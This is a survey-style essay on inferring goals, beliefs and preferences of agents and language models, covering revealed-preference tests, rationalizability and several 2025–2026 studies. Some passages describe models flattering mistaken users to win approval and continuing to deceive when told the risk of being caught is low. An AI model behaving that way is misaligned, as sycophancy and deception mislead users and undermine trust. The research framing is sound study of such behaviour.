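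Preferring the simplest pair, as scientists prefer simple theories, does little to identify the agent's goal. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward function. Running the planner on the reward function gives the policy, so no pair can have a much shorter program than the policy alone. The degenerate pairs come close to this limit because each adds only a short instruction to the policy's program, such as giving a reward of 1 for whatever the program does. Reversing both the planner and the reward function also adds very little length, so simplicity barely distinguishes a robot that wants to be early from one that wants to be late.

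Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the true pair of planner and reward for a human is far from the simplest. In one experiment, thinking about digits from their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct planner would have to include the exact size of this bias and of many others. Views about which behaviour is rational also differ between cultures, and even one person's views change over time. The policy alone does not determine which behaviour is rational, so the pair has to specify this too, which makes its description longer.

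This part of the case is a conjecture, and it is weaker for machines. If the delivery robot's designers gave it a short planner and a clear goal, that true pair might be the shortest program for its routes. It could then be the simplest pair, though only by a small margin. The result also depends on choosing a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the true pair has the shortest description.

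Looking inside the agent can help identify its goal where simplicity doesn't. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and only one unlikely hand would beat it, but Bob has been betting very confidently. She calls. She might want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she might be in love with Bob, want him to win, and have judged from his confidence that he will. If her decision procedure estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above a half, she wants the money. If it estimates that chance from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is below a half, she wants Bob to win.

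To use this evidence, the observer has to know that the part of the procedure labelled as an estimate of winning really is one. Designers usually know this about their own software, but it is much harder to establish for a brain or for a neural network whose parts nobody has labelled.

### Utility over whole histories

If the description of the present situation includes the past, the reward function can also depend on everything that has happened so far. It can then assign a reward of 1 to the agent's exact history and 0 to every other history, which makes any behavior optimal.

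Even the scheduling agent that paid three pence and ended up with its original delivery slot maximises such a function. Its preferences among slots form a cycle, but its utility function can rank histories instead of slots and give the highest value to the history in which the agent pays a penny three times.

Finding a utility function that fits an agent's past actions tells an observer nothing about what it will do next, because other functions fit equally well and imply different actions. Suppose a delivery robot has taken the long route for 30 days. One function assigns a utility of 1 to histories in which it takes the long route again on day 31, and another assigns 1 to histories in which it switches to the short route. Both fit the record. To predict anything, the observer has to restrict what the utility function can depend on, for example to the parcel's arrival time.

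### What no belief can justify

Once the observer assumes a particular goal for the robot, some actions no longer make sense under any belief. Suppose the robot wants only to save time, and a third route always takes 31 minutes. The long route always takes 16, so it is faster than the third route whether the short route is clear or blocked. Game theorists say the long route strictly dominates the third. If the robot takes the 31-minute route anyway, the observer has to give up her assumption about its goal, its planning or the routes it knows.

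An action can also be impossible to justify even if no single alternative always beats it. For example, a canal path might take 15 minutes when the short route is clear and 20 when it is blocked, because of the diverted traffic. It beats the long route on clear days and the short route on blocked ones, but it never has the lowest average time, whatever the chance p of a blockage. It takes 15 + 5p minutes on average, against 10 + 20p for the short route and 16 for the long one. The short route is fastest on average when p is below 0.3, and the long route is fastest when p is above 0.3. At exactly 0.3, both take 16 minutes and the canal path takes 16.5.

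Neither the short route nor the long route beats the canal path in both cases, but a random mixture of the two does on average. If the robot takes the short route at random one time in four and the long route otherwise, it averages 14.5 minutes when the short route is clear and 19.5 when it is blocked, half a minute faster than the canal path in each case. In general, when there are finitely many options, no belief makes an action best exactly when some other action, or some random mixture of actions, does better in every case.

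This test assumes that the robot minimises expected time. A robot that instead minimises the most time it could lose by choosing wrongly would take the canal path, where it could lose at most five minutes, compared with six on the long route and 14 on the short one. The observer can rule out the canal path only if she also knows the robot's standard of rationality.

In a game, assuming that the other players are rational rules out more of the beliefs that could explain an action. Suppose the short route is blocked only when a rival company's robot crosses it. The rival can cross and take 20 minutes, or use a bridge and take 15. Our robot's best reply is to take the detour if it believes the rival will cross. But crossing is always slower for the rival, so if the rival is rational and wants to save time, it will use the bridge. Our robot should therefore expect a clear road and take the short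 route.

Bernheim and Pearce's rationalizability applies this reasoning repeatedly. It removes every strategy that is never a best reply, then every strategy that was a best reply only to those already removed, and so on until no more can be removed. The strategies that remain are rationalizable. The detour makes sense only if the robot believes its rival may be irrational, so it is not rationalizable.

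### Flattery from a mistaken model

*Epistemic Traps* uses a similar procedure for an agent that learns from experience. Xu and colleagues start with all the agent's possible actions and repeatedly remove any action that is not best under any belief the agent could learn from the remaining actions. To model sycophancy, they imagine a chatbot whose goal is approval and that can either agree with a mistaken user or correct him.

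They give the chatbot a model that can't represent the world correctly. It assumes that if agreeing wins approval with probability θ, correcting must win it with probability 1 − θ. It therefore can't consider the possibility that users like both. Suppose it agrees a share s of the time, and that users really approve of agreement with probability a and of corrections with probability h. The value of θ that best fits its experience is then:

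θ = s × a + (1 − s) × (1 − h)

Suppose users approve of 70% of agreeing answers and 80% of corrections. A chatbot with a correct model would always correct mistakes. But this one assumes that if agreeing wins approval with probability θ, correcting wins it with probability 1 − θ. If it starts by always agreeing, it estimates that θ is 0.7, concludes that corrections would win approval only 30% of the time, and keeps agreeing. If it starts by always correcting, it estimates that θ is 0.2 and keeps correcting. Both habits are self-confirming, so both are rationalizable.

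If users approve less often, 30% of the time for agreement and 40% for corrections, the chatbot keeps switching between the two. When it agrees, it learns that θ is 0.3 and switches to correcting. It then learns that θ is 0.6 and switches back. Flattery stops being rationalizable only if users approve of agreement less than half the time and of corrections more than half the time. With rates of 40% and 80%, for example, θ stays below 0.5 however the chatbot behaves.

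Xu and colleagues had language models from six families choose repeatedly between the two kinds of answer, with the results of the last ten choices in the prompt. The models were mostly honest where the theory predicted honesty. They tended to get stuck on one kind of answer when both usually won approval, and to switch back and forth when neither did.

These results fit the theory, but a program with no model of users would also produce them if it repeated an answer after approval and changed it after disapproval. Such a program would switch often when approval is rare and settle on honesty when only honesty wins approval.

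In their second experiment, Xu and colleagues tried to control the models' beliefs directly. Honesty earned 10 points, while deception earned 100 if it succeeded and lost 100 if it failed, so deception was worthwhile only if the chance of being caught was below 0.45. Models whose prompts described a very low risk kept deceiving almost every time, even when deception was nearly certain to be caught. An agent that could never believe the risk was above 0.1 would do the same, but so would a model that was simply playing the overconfident character in its prompt.

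### What observers can reasonably assume

People do judge one another's goals, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that they didn't learn these by observation alone. *Humans interpreting humans*, a later essay in the same line of work, suggests that the assumptions come from similar mental machinery, much of which people use both to understand themselves and to interpret others. If someone turns red, shouts and throws a punch, for example, nearly everyone will say that he is angry, and he will probably agree. One person's judgement of what another wants is therefore evidence of what the other person wants.

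This is a good reason to trust people's judgements of one another, but a much weaker one to trust their judgements of machines, which did not inherit human mental mechanisms. An observer who sees a delivery robot circle a lamp-post may think it is confused or playing, because that is what circling would mean in a child or a dog. The essay also warns researchers that when they adjust a model until its agent looks reasonable, they are building in their own view of human rationality.

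Designers can rule out bad planning as an explanation for an agent's behavior by giving the agent a fixed rule for choosing actions. Wilson and colleagues build agents that always balance getting the outcomes they prefer against reducing their uncertainty. If such an agent behaves strangely, its designers can put this down to mistaken beliefs, unusual preferences or a faulty model of the world. This reasoning only holds for agents that really work this way. An observer who makes the same assumption about an unfamiliar robot may mistake its faults for preferences.

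Restricting the possible goals also helps. In Baker and colleagues' mazes, an alien's goal could be to reach a place, perhaps with one stop on the way, but not simply to do whatever it did. Simplicity then becomes useful, because an observer who assumes a fixed way of planning can compare simple and complicated goals by how well each predicts the next trip. However, if a robot's real goal isn't among those the observer considers, the observer will still attribute one of them to it.

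An observer can also ask how much it helps to attribute a goal at all. Baker and colleagues outlined a method for comparing goal-based explanations with ones that treat the moving thing as an inanimate object or as an animal without intentions. A measure of goal-directedness can likewise compare a goal-based prediction with a baseline that ignores goals.

Suppose the delivery robot takes the long route on 80 of 100 mornings. The observer predicts each choice by assuming that the robot trusts the traffic forecast and wants to save time. She gives her predicted route a probability of 0.9 each morning and is right 90 times. An efficient code uses log₂(1/q) bits to record an outcome that was given probability q, so better predictions make the record shorter. With her predictions, the record takes about 47 bits, compared with 100 if each route is given a probability of 0.5. Attributing the goal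 therefore seems to shorten the record by about 53 bits.

But part of this saving comes from the robot's habits. A baseline that gives the long route a probability of 0.8 every morning needs only 72 bits, so the goal saves 25 bits beyond what habit alone explains. For the robot that takes the long route every day because of the tram-track ban, the goal would save nothing beyond habit, since always predicting the long route would be right every time without assuming a goal.

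A good score is evidence that the robot's behaviour responds to something like a goal, but it can't show which planner and reward function are correct. A robot that wants to be late but always chooses the worst actions for that goal would get the same score. The score also depends on which mornings the observer has seen. If the traffic forecast never changes, a robot with a real goal can seem to act from habit, so the observer may have to change the forecast to find out whether the robot's choices change too.

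## Testing whether a system's choices fit stable preferences

Economists also test a buyer by changing the conditions. They vary the prices, record the purchases, and check whether a single set of preferences could explain all the purchases. They don't have to guess what the buyer wants, and the buyer can be a person or a program.

### Two orders that no preference explains

Suppose a program has £10 a week to spend on coffee and tea for an office. In the first week, coffee costs £2 a packet and tea costs £1, and the program buys four packets of coffee and two of tea. In the second week, coffee costs £1 and tea costs £2, and it buys two packets of coffee and four of tea. Each order costs £10, but in each week the other order would have cost £8.

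In the first week, the program could have bought the second order plus £2 worth of extra coffee or tea. It bought the first order instead, so it apparently prefers that one. A week later, it could have bought the first order plus some extra, but it bought the second. If the program prefers more coffee and tea to less, no stable preference fits both choices.

A buyer reveals a preference for bundle x over bundle y by choosing x when y costs no more. If the buyer chooses x over z and z over y, that also reveals a preference for x over y. The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, requires that a buyer who reveals a preference for x over y never chooses y at prices where x is strictly cheaper. The office program violates GARP with only two orders.

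In 1967, the economist Sydney Afriat proved that this axiom covers everything utility theory implies about such a record. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, explains that a finite set of choices from budgets satisfies GARP exactly when some well-behaved utility function makes every chosen bundle the best one the buyer could afford. "Well-behaved" means that the function has no sudden jumps, rises as the buyer gets more, and never favours extremes over a mixture of them. Afriat's theorem also gives an equivalent condition that a computer can check. It must be possible to find numbers u and λ, with every λ positive, such that for any two choices s and t:

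u_s − u_t ≤ λ_t × (cost of bundle s at prices t − cost of bundle t at prices t)

Here u_t is the utility of the bundle in week t, and λ_t is what an extra pound was worth that week. For the office program, the first week gives u₂ − u₁ ≤ −2λ₁ and the second gives u₁ − u₂ ≤ −2λ₂. Adding the two gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both λs are positive.

GARP either holds or fails, so Afriat later proposed an efficiency index to measure how far a buyer falls short. An analyst multiplies each budget by a factor e, and counts a choice as evidence of preference only if the rejected bundle would have fitted within the smaller budget. The index is the largest e at which the contradictions disappear. With e at 0.9, the office program's budget shrinks to £9, and each £8 order would still leave £1 unspent, so the contradiction remains. With e at 0.8, the budget is £8 and nothing is left over,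 so the contradiction disappears. The program's index is 0.8, and a buyer with no violations scores 1.

A score of 1 does not quite guarantee that GARP holds. Suppose the program's second order had been three packets of coffee and four of tea, on a budget of £11. At the first week's prices this order costs exactly £10, so the program could have bought it then. At the second week's prices the first order costs only £8. Together these comparisons violate GARP, but any cut to the budgets removes the first one, so the index is still 1. Andrews proves that such ties have zero probability if the tester draws prices at random from a continuous range and the buyer always spends the whole budget.

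A good score also means little if the budgets make violations unlikely. On the office's two budgets, a violation requires buying more than 3⅓ packets of the expensive drink in both weeks, coffee in one and tea in the other. If the program each week picked a random amount of the expensive drink, from none to the maximum of five packets, and spent the rest on the other drink, it would exceed 3⅓ packets one time in three. It would therefore pass the two-week test eight times out of nine with no preferences. Testers need many budgets that cross one another before a pass is much evidence of stable preferences.

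### Rankings from pairwise choices

Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 budgets of this kind in 2023. Andrews reports that the choices concerned risk, time, other people's welfare and food, and that the average efficiency index was above 0.997 in every area, higher than people scored in comparable experiments. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and each problem involved only two goods and a limited number of budgets. Andrews accepts that the tests were strong enough for their purpose, but suggests that richer ones might catch more violations. He also cites a 2026 study by Tak and colleagues that found widespread violations of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms in language models, and fewer when the models reasoned longer before answering.

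In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between pairs of outcomes rather than make shopping decisions, then fitted a utility to each outcome. According to Andrews, they found that larger models mostly satisfy the axioms of expected utility but sometimes have unappealing goals that emerged in training.

Zhou and Ackerman repeated this procedure in June 2026 for *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, using seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. The outcomes came from four domains. Three involved saving the lives of people of various religions, people of various countries, and animals of various species, and the fourth was a list of 136 political policies. For each model and domain, they fitted a number to every outcome so that a wider gap between two numbers meant a higher chance of the model choosing the higher-numbered outcome.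 On the 5% of pairs they left out of the fitting, these numbers predicted the models' choices with a mean accuracy of 0.944. The lowest accuracy for any model and domain was 0.889.

A model could settle many of these pairs by always saving more lives, without any view about religions or countries, and the models did almost always rank saving more members of a group above saving fewer. Accuracy was lowest for policies, where no such rule exists, but still averaged 0.921. The rankings also contained strong opinions. Five of the seven models ranked a nationwide abortion ban last among the policies, and Kimi K2.5 valued saving two humans about as highly as saving 60 African elephants.

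In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (July 2026) looked for where such preferences break down. They offered twelve models a choice of investments, each described by its expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of risk. A model had to answer at once with a single token, the unit of text that it produces at each step. It gives every possible token a score, and the probability of each token is proportional to e^(score / τ), so a higher temperature, τ, makes the choice more random. Baker and colleagues use the same rule for imperfect planning, with β in place of 1/τ. Buchanan and Foster show that this rule is exactly a standard economic model of choice, in which a person picks the option with the highest utility plus random noise. Economists have to infer a person's utilities from what she picks, but Buchanan and Foster could read the scores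 of open-weight models directly. For closed models, they sampled many answers.

They ran six diagnostics. A model should answer with one of the options, treat two labels for the same investment alike, and favour an investment with a higher return and lower risk. Its choices should form a consistent order across separate prompts. As an investment gradually improves from worse than a reference to better, the model should pass through a point of indifference. Finally, adding a third option that is worse than both others should not change the odds between them.

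The models did almost perfectly on the order of their choices, on taking the plainly better investment, and on gradual changes. They did worst on labels and on the irrelevant third option. Suppose a model chooses A over B with odds of 3 to 1, and the odds fall to 1.5 to 1 when a clearly worse option C is added. The model still prefers A, but its preference appears half as strong. If another change in presentation, such as moving an option to a new position, pushed the odds further towards B, the choice could reverse. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of preferences is relatively stable but their intensity is not, and that this instability is visible only when a model is close to indifferent.

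They then estimated each model's attitude to risk by assuming that the value of an investment is μ − β(σ² + μ²), where μ is its expected return, σ is its standard deviation and β is the model's aversion to risk. For example, an investment with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10% is worth 0.05 − 0.0125β, and one with an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 20% is worth 0.12 − 0.0544β, so a model prefers the safer investment if its β is above about 1.67. Every model was averse to risk, but to different degrees, so a customer's portfolio could depend on which company's model she asked.

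### Prices, principles and diagnoses

Putting a number on a preference is harder than ranking preferences. In August 2026, Ford, Bahk and colleagues tested this on six models in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, using flights, apartments and hotels. Each model read a description of a user's tastes and estimated the most the user would pay for an item. It also read about two items with their prices and estimated how much the second price would have to change to make the user indifferent between them.

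Suppose a model estimates that a traveller would pay up to $200 for hotel A, listed at $120, and up to $150 for hotel B, listed at $100. She would then gain $80 from booking A and $50 from booking B, so B would have to be $30 cheaper to match A. If the model gives $10 instead, no single pair of values for the hotels fits all three answers. A second check uses a chain of offers. The price changes needed to switch her from A to B and from B to C should add up to the change needed to switch her directly from A to C.

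Ford and colleagues averaged repeated answers to each question and gave every item the value that best fitted the averages. Large inconsistencies remained, especially between the two kinds of question, and repeating the questions could not remove them. Ford and colleagues conclude that no single utility function can faithfully summarise the judgments. Their test assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the user whatever she buys, so strictly it rules out only utility functions of that kind. The models were also judging someone else's preferences, so the results count more against using a model as a stand-in for a customer than against the model having preferences of its own.

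Models can also state general principles that their choices don't follow. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, compared stated preferences with revealed ones. They wrote 23 general questions, such as whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and paired each with specific scenarios, such as a self-driving car that must swerve into one person or hit five. They measured the gap between how often a model endorsed a principle, across ten paraphrases of the general question, and how often its choices in the scenarios followed that principle. A model that endorsed a principle nine times in ten and followed it half the time would have a gap of 0.4. The average gap was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and minor changes of wording often reversed a choice.

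Both models are now old. Some of the gaps may also not be inconsistencies. One general question was whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner. In the matching scenario, the model played Peter, a man choosing between two women. A model could answer that most people care more about looks and have Peter choose the richer woman without contradicting itself. Other scenarios changed the stakes, and someone who would sacrifice one person to save five might reasonably hesitate to sacrifice two.

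*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) infers a model's preferences from decisions with uncertain results rather than relying on abstract principles. *Utility Engineering* had asked models directly whether they would prefer, for example, a 10% fall in global poverty or the gift of a horse. Yamin and colleagues instead gave medical cases to two settings of GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. In separate prompts, each model gave the probability that the patient was ill and chose whether to diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer.

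Together, these two answers can show how the model weighs its mistakes. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 5 for a missed illness and 0.5 for deferring. If the probability of illness is p, the expected penalty is 1 − p for diagnosing the illness and 5p for ruling it out. A model with these penalties should rule the illness out when p is below 0.1, diagnose it when p is above 0.5, and defer in between. Yamin and colleagues worked backwards from each model's decisions to find the penalties that made those decisions most probable.

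The models' decisions fitted such costs substantially but not perfectly. The models described their own costs poorly, whether asked about the type of case in general or about a particular patient, and struggled to adopt different costs when told to. The inferred costs predicted decisions much better than the stated ones did, so a hospital wanting to know how a model trades missed illnesses against false alarms would do better to study its decisions than to ask it. Inferring costs this way relies on the reported probabilities being close to whatever the model acts on. Otherwise, a difference in belief will look like a difference in values.

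### Whether a preferred prize improves the work

In all these tests, a model chooses or judges. Zhou and Ackerman then tested whether the outcomes that models choose also motivate them. They had the same seven models write essays, abstracts for grant proposals and reports on technical incidents, and translate passages from Chinese into English. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The two versions of each prompt differed only in this outcome, which came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one version and the bottom third in the other.

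Three other language models judged each pair of entries without seeing the prizes. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and could declare a tie, and a majority vote decided the result. If the models that wrote the entries cared about the outcomes they had ranked highly, their entries for those outcomes should have won more often.

Entries with the preferred prize did not reliably win more often than the entries they were paired with. More than half of the 8,400 pairs were ties, and the entry with the preferred prize won 51.2% of the rest (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of seven models and four tasks showed a reliable advantage.

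That result would mean little unless the judges could tell good work from bad and something in a prompt could improve the work, so Zhou and Ackerman ran three further comparisons. In the first, one prompt offered money for a children's hospital and added a plea to make the greatest possible effort, and the other offered money for the hospital without the plea. In the second, one prompt told the model it was "world-class" at the task and the other told it it was "skilled". In the third, one prompt offered a harmful outcome as the prize and the other offered no prize. The table shows how often work from the first prompt in each pair beat work from the second, leaving out ties.

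| Comparison | All tasks | Essays | Grant abstracts | Incident reports | Translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred prize or less preferred prize | 51.2% | 50.2% | 53.8% | 52.7% | 47.9% |
| Plea for effort or no plea | 76.8% | 84.0% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 61.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" | 61.2% | 74.4% | 60.8% | 55.1% | 54.4% |
| Harmful prize or no prize | 40.5% | 40.8% | 29.9% | 46.9% | 44.4% |

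The plea for effort made a reliable difference in 25 of the 28 combinations. It also changed measurable features of the writing. For instance, incident reports grew by about 66 words, and essays used more rare words. The preferred prize produced no such changes that held up after Zhou and Ackerman corrected for the number of features they checked.

Wider gaps between prizes in a model's ranking did not reliably lead to more wins, and even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than a competition with nothing at stake. So the results probably can't be explained by the gap between the prizes being too small to matter. Entries written for a preferred prize were also no better than ordinary entries, which had easily lost to entries written after the plea for effort. That doesn't fit the explanation that the models were already doing their best for both prizes, as a person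 might if she didn't mind the effort. Letting the models reason before writing their essays made no difference.

The models may not have believed the prizes were real, and this is harder to rule out. An agent that thought the sponsor was fictional would have no reason to work harder for it, whatever it preferred. Harmful prizes lowered the quality of the work, so the models were not ignoring this part of the prompt. But training that discourages models from helping with harmful projects could have that effect even if they thought the project was imaginary. Zhou and Ackerman also didn't test the strongest models, because of the cost, and they acknowledge that preferences might guide behaviour in settings they haven't tried.

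Zhou and Ackerman describe an earlier 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. Advising someone where to donate is close to choosing between outcomes, so a model may use the same preference ranking for both. Writing a better essay to bring about an outcome requires the model to work for that outcome as well as want it.

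### Why the verdicts differ

The researchers reached different verdicts largely because they measured different things. Choosing between two items requires only ranking them. Suppose a model's answers put A's value at $20 more than B's, B's at $10 more than C's, and A's at $50 more than C's. These answers rank the items consistently, but the first two differences add up to $30, not $50. This is why Buchanan and Foster could find orderly choices while Ford and colleagues found inconsistent prices. The unstable intensities in the investment study suggest that the same weakness was present there.

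Consistent preferences need not affect effort. A wine critic can rank a hundred bottles with complete consistency and still not work any harder when promised the best one. Her ranking describes her judgments, but it would take a separate test to show whether it also describes her goals. For goals, List required that a change in the state should change the action. Zhou and Ackerman applied much the same test to preferences when they swapped one prize for another, and the essays failed it.

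The fitted rankings are therefore a good guide to which of two policies a model will pick, but a poor guide to how hard it will work. An observer should also be wary of any figure the model gives for how much better one option is than another.

### Goldstein's argument

In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that the way language models produce text makes the inconsistencies unavoidable. A model gives a probability to each possible next word, then outputs either the most probable word or one drawn at random according to the probabilities. An agent picks the action it expects to be best. Goldstein argues that this is a different kind of task from picking the most likely description of an action, and that no amount of training will turn one into the other.

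He assumes that an ideal model's word probabilities respect meaning. For example, the probability of "yes" after "Is A true?" should equal that of "no" after "Is A not true?" He also assumes that the model is uncertain about what to prefer, as it is about most things people write. Suppose its answers reflect these probabilities for different rankings of three actions:

| Ranking, best first | Probability |
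|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.4 |
| B, C, A | 0.2 |
| C, A, B | 0.2 |
| C, B, A | 0.2 |

When someone asks the model to choose between A and B, the rankings that favour A have a total probability of 0.6, so it answers A. It likewise chooses B over C and C over A, each with a probability of 0.6. Every ranking in the table is consistent, but the model's most probable answers form a cycle that a trader could use as a money pump. A group of voters can produce the same cycle even when each voter is consistent.

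Stated probabilities have a similar problem. Let A and B be events that cannot both happen, and suppose the model gives these chances to three sets of estimates:

| Chance that this set is right | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

The model's most probable answers are 30% for A and 40% for B. But the second and third sets both give 30% for "A or B", so the model gives that answer with probability 0.6, even though its first two answers add up to 70%. If it bets at these odds on tickets that pay $100, it will buy A for $30 and B for $40 and sell "A or B" for $30, losing $40 whatever happens. A person with the same uncertainty could instead average the three sets and answer 21% for A, 25% for B and 46% for "A or B", which is the sum of the first two.

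The experiments support only part of this. Buchanan and Foster asked about each pair of investments in a separate prompt, the situation Goldstein has in mind, and the most probable answers almost never formed a cycle. Uncertainty alone isn't enough to produce a cycle. If a model gave a probability of 0.5 to the order A, B, C, 0.3 to A, C, B and 0.2 to B, A, C, it would be uncertain but still choose A over B, B over C and A over C. Goldstein recognises that much depends on whether the rankings a model gives weight to mostly agree. For investments they probably do, since nearly everyone who writes about money favours higher returns and lower risk.

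Random sampling makes cycles more likely, even when a model's underlying scores rank the options consistently. If a model prefers A to B, B to C and A to C with a probability of 0.9 each, and draws its three answers independently, they will form a cycle 9% of the time. A trader could occasionally exploit these cycles. Zhou and Ackerman turned the randomness off when they collected preferences, so their rankings describe a model's most probable answers and are more consistent than the answers a user would see.

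Goldstein's mechanism doesn't explain the inconsistent prices well. If a model drew its answers at random from several consistent sets of values, the averages would be consistent too, just as 21% and 25% add up to 46%. Ford and colleagues tested averages and still found large gaps. A likelier explanation is that changing the form of the question changes the values behind the answers. That would violate an assumption Goldstein makes for the sake of argument, that the models' probabilities respect meaning.

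Goldstein points out that a model can avoid inconsistency if all the questions come in one conversation, because it can read its earlier answers and keep to them. Gu and colleagues noticed this tendency and started a new session for each question so that it wouldn't hide inconsistencies. Goldstein suggests that each conversation might then have its own agent, with preferences that settle as the conversation goes on, while the underlying model has none. He adds that people might one day use money pumps to strip a rogue system of its resources, and that keeping conversations short would make it easier to exploit. This defence looks unreliable, given the near-perfect orderings in the investment study.

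He also argues that a model's word probabilities explain its output better than beliefs and desires do. But a chess program's search also explains its moves, and Dennett's onlooker can still predict them by supposing that the program wants to win. In a footnote, Goldstein leaves open whether language models might choose options with probabilities that rise with the options' value. Buchanan and Foster use a formula of this form. They add that it guarantees a consistent order only within a single prompt, so only experiments can show whether the order holds from one prompt to the next.

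### What a pass leaves open

Andrews points out that if a model passes a complete test such as GARP, no further analysis of the same choices can show that it failed to maximise a utility function. But passing is weak evidence about what produced the choices. Suppose the office program is only instructed to spend half its budget on each drink. At the first week's prices it buys two and a half packets of coffee and five of tea, and at the second week's it buys the reverse. It will satisfy GARP at any prices, because its orders always maximise the number of coffee packets multiplied by the number of tea packets. The program never does this multiplication and has no record of what anyone likes to drink.

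Passing also doesn't mean that people can make sense of the choices. A program that spent its £10 on whatever got it the most cardboard by weight would also satisfy GARP. Economists would call its orders rationalizable, since a utility function fits them. The office staff, who assume that it is trying to please coffee and tea drinkers, would find the orders baffling until somebody realized that it was choosing by the weight of the cardboard. The axioms don't rule out terrible goals either, so Andrews proposes using the tests alongside other ways of training and evaluating models.

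Somebody may also have chosen the system's preferences. Buchanan and Foster trained an open model to have particular levels of risk aversion, and its choices then closely matched their targets. A customer who tested that model would find stable preferences and could easily mistake the levels of risk aversion the two economists had chosen for a considered view about risk.

A model that passes a GARP test with one prompt may fail with another. According to Andrews, Wen found in 2025 that telling a model to act as an economist or a biotechnology expert substantially reduced how well it satisfied GARP. Andrews recommends giving the model one role for each batch of questions and testing its consistency within that role, since its choices as a forecaster need not match its choices as a shopper. The result then applies only to that role, and anyone who plans to use the model in another would have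 to run the test again.

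## Whether attributed beliefs predict what language models do

People also fail strict tests of consistency, yet we predict one another fairly well by assuming that people do what makes sense given their beliefs and desires. According to interpretationism, a system that we can predict this way has beliefs and desires. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, quote a version from the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman (2025). On Goldstein and Lederman's view, a system has certain beliefs and desires exactly when we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has those beliefs and desires.

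*AI Wellbeing* (2025) counts Davidson and Dennett as interpretationists. It gives the example of a simulated character, run by a language model, whose description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. Without that goal, little would connect the character's many conversations that day or explain why the party gradually took shape.

This standard is not very demanding, and McCarthy's thermostat might meet it. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) stress that it allows very simple creatures to have beliefs, and that it differs sharply from views on which beliefs require consciousness, sentience or intelligence.

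Other philosophers think that a belief also requires an internal state that represents the world and helps produce the action. If the delivery robot looked up every move in an enormous table, an observer might predict it well by supposing that it thought the short route was blocked, but nothing inside it would track the traffic. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein examine both internal representations and dispositions to act. They survey several theories of what makes an internal state represent something, and argue that language models meet key conditions of each.

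In 2022, the computer scientist Murray Shanahan warned that words such as "believes" and "knows" can mislead people about language models, which fundamentally predict likely next words. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, add that even experts who use such words can end up assuming the understanding or agency in dispute. People credited ELIZA, an early chatbot, with understanding because of superficial cues. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever reply that this impression soon fades with ELIZA but survives long conversations with current models. Freire and colleagues answer that better performance might only strengthen the illusion. People's impressions can't settle this disagreement, so it would help to have a test that a model without coherent beliefs would fail.

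### One hidden number behind sixteen answers

Smolin, an economist, and Wilder, a computer scientist, designed such a test. They collected 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, a model read details about a patient, such as age, weight and medical history, and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which most players try to find out who is secretly a werewolf, and judged whether a certain player was one. In the third, it read about a social science experiment and judged which of two conditions would produce the higher average result.

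Each model answered 16 prompts about every case. The table shows them for the kidney patients.

| Kind of prompt | How many | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 3 | How likely is it that this patient has the disease? |
| Plain decision | 1 | Should this patient be screened? |
| Threshold | 4 | Screen the patient if the probability is at least 10% |
| Bet | 4 | Gain 9 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 if not |
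| Cost of mistakes | 4 | Missing a sick patient is 9 times as bad as screening a healthy one |

The last three examples are the same problem in different words. If p is the probability of disease, the bet gains an average of 9p − (1 − p) = 10p − 1 points, so it is worth taking when p is above 10%. Failing to screen has an expected loss of 9p and screening has an expected loss of 1 − p, so the threshold is again 10%. Smolin and Wilder also used versions with thresholds of 5%, 20% and 33.3%.

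They then supposed that all 16 answers about a patient came from a single hidden number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief that the patient was ill. Their rule for yes-or-no decisions amounts to this:

odds of saying yes = (odds of z ÷ odds of t)^b

The odds of a probability x are x ÷ (1 − x). The threshold t is the degree of belief at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no, and b, which must be positive, controls how sharply its answers change around that point. If t is 0.1 and b is 2, a model with a belief of 0.05 says yes about 18% of the time, and one with a belief of 0.2 says yes about 84% of the time. With a very large b, the model would almost always say yes above the threshold and no below it. When a prompt asks for a probability, the model's answers scatter around z.

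Smolin and Wilder restrict the link between belief and action because otherwise a single number could encode any behaviour. For example, a number with 13 digits after the decimal point could store a model's 13 decisions about a patient, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The decisions could be read off the digits even if the model chose at random, but the number would not be a belief about kidneys. The rule above makes the number work like a belief by requiring that a stronger belief that the patient is ill always makes screening more likely.

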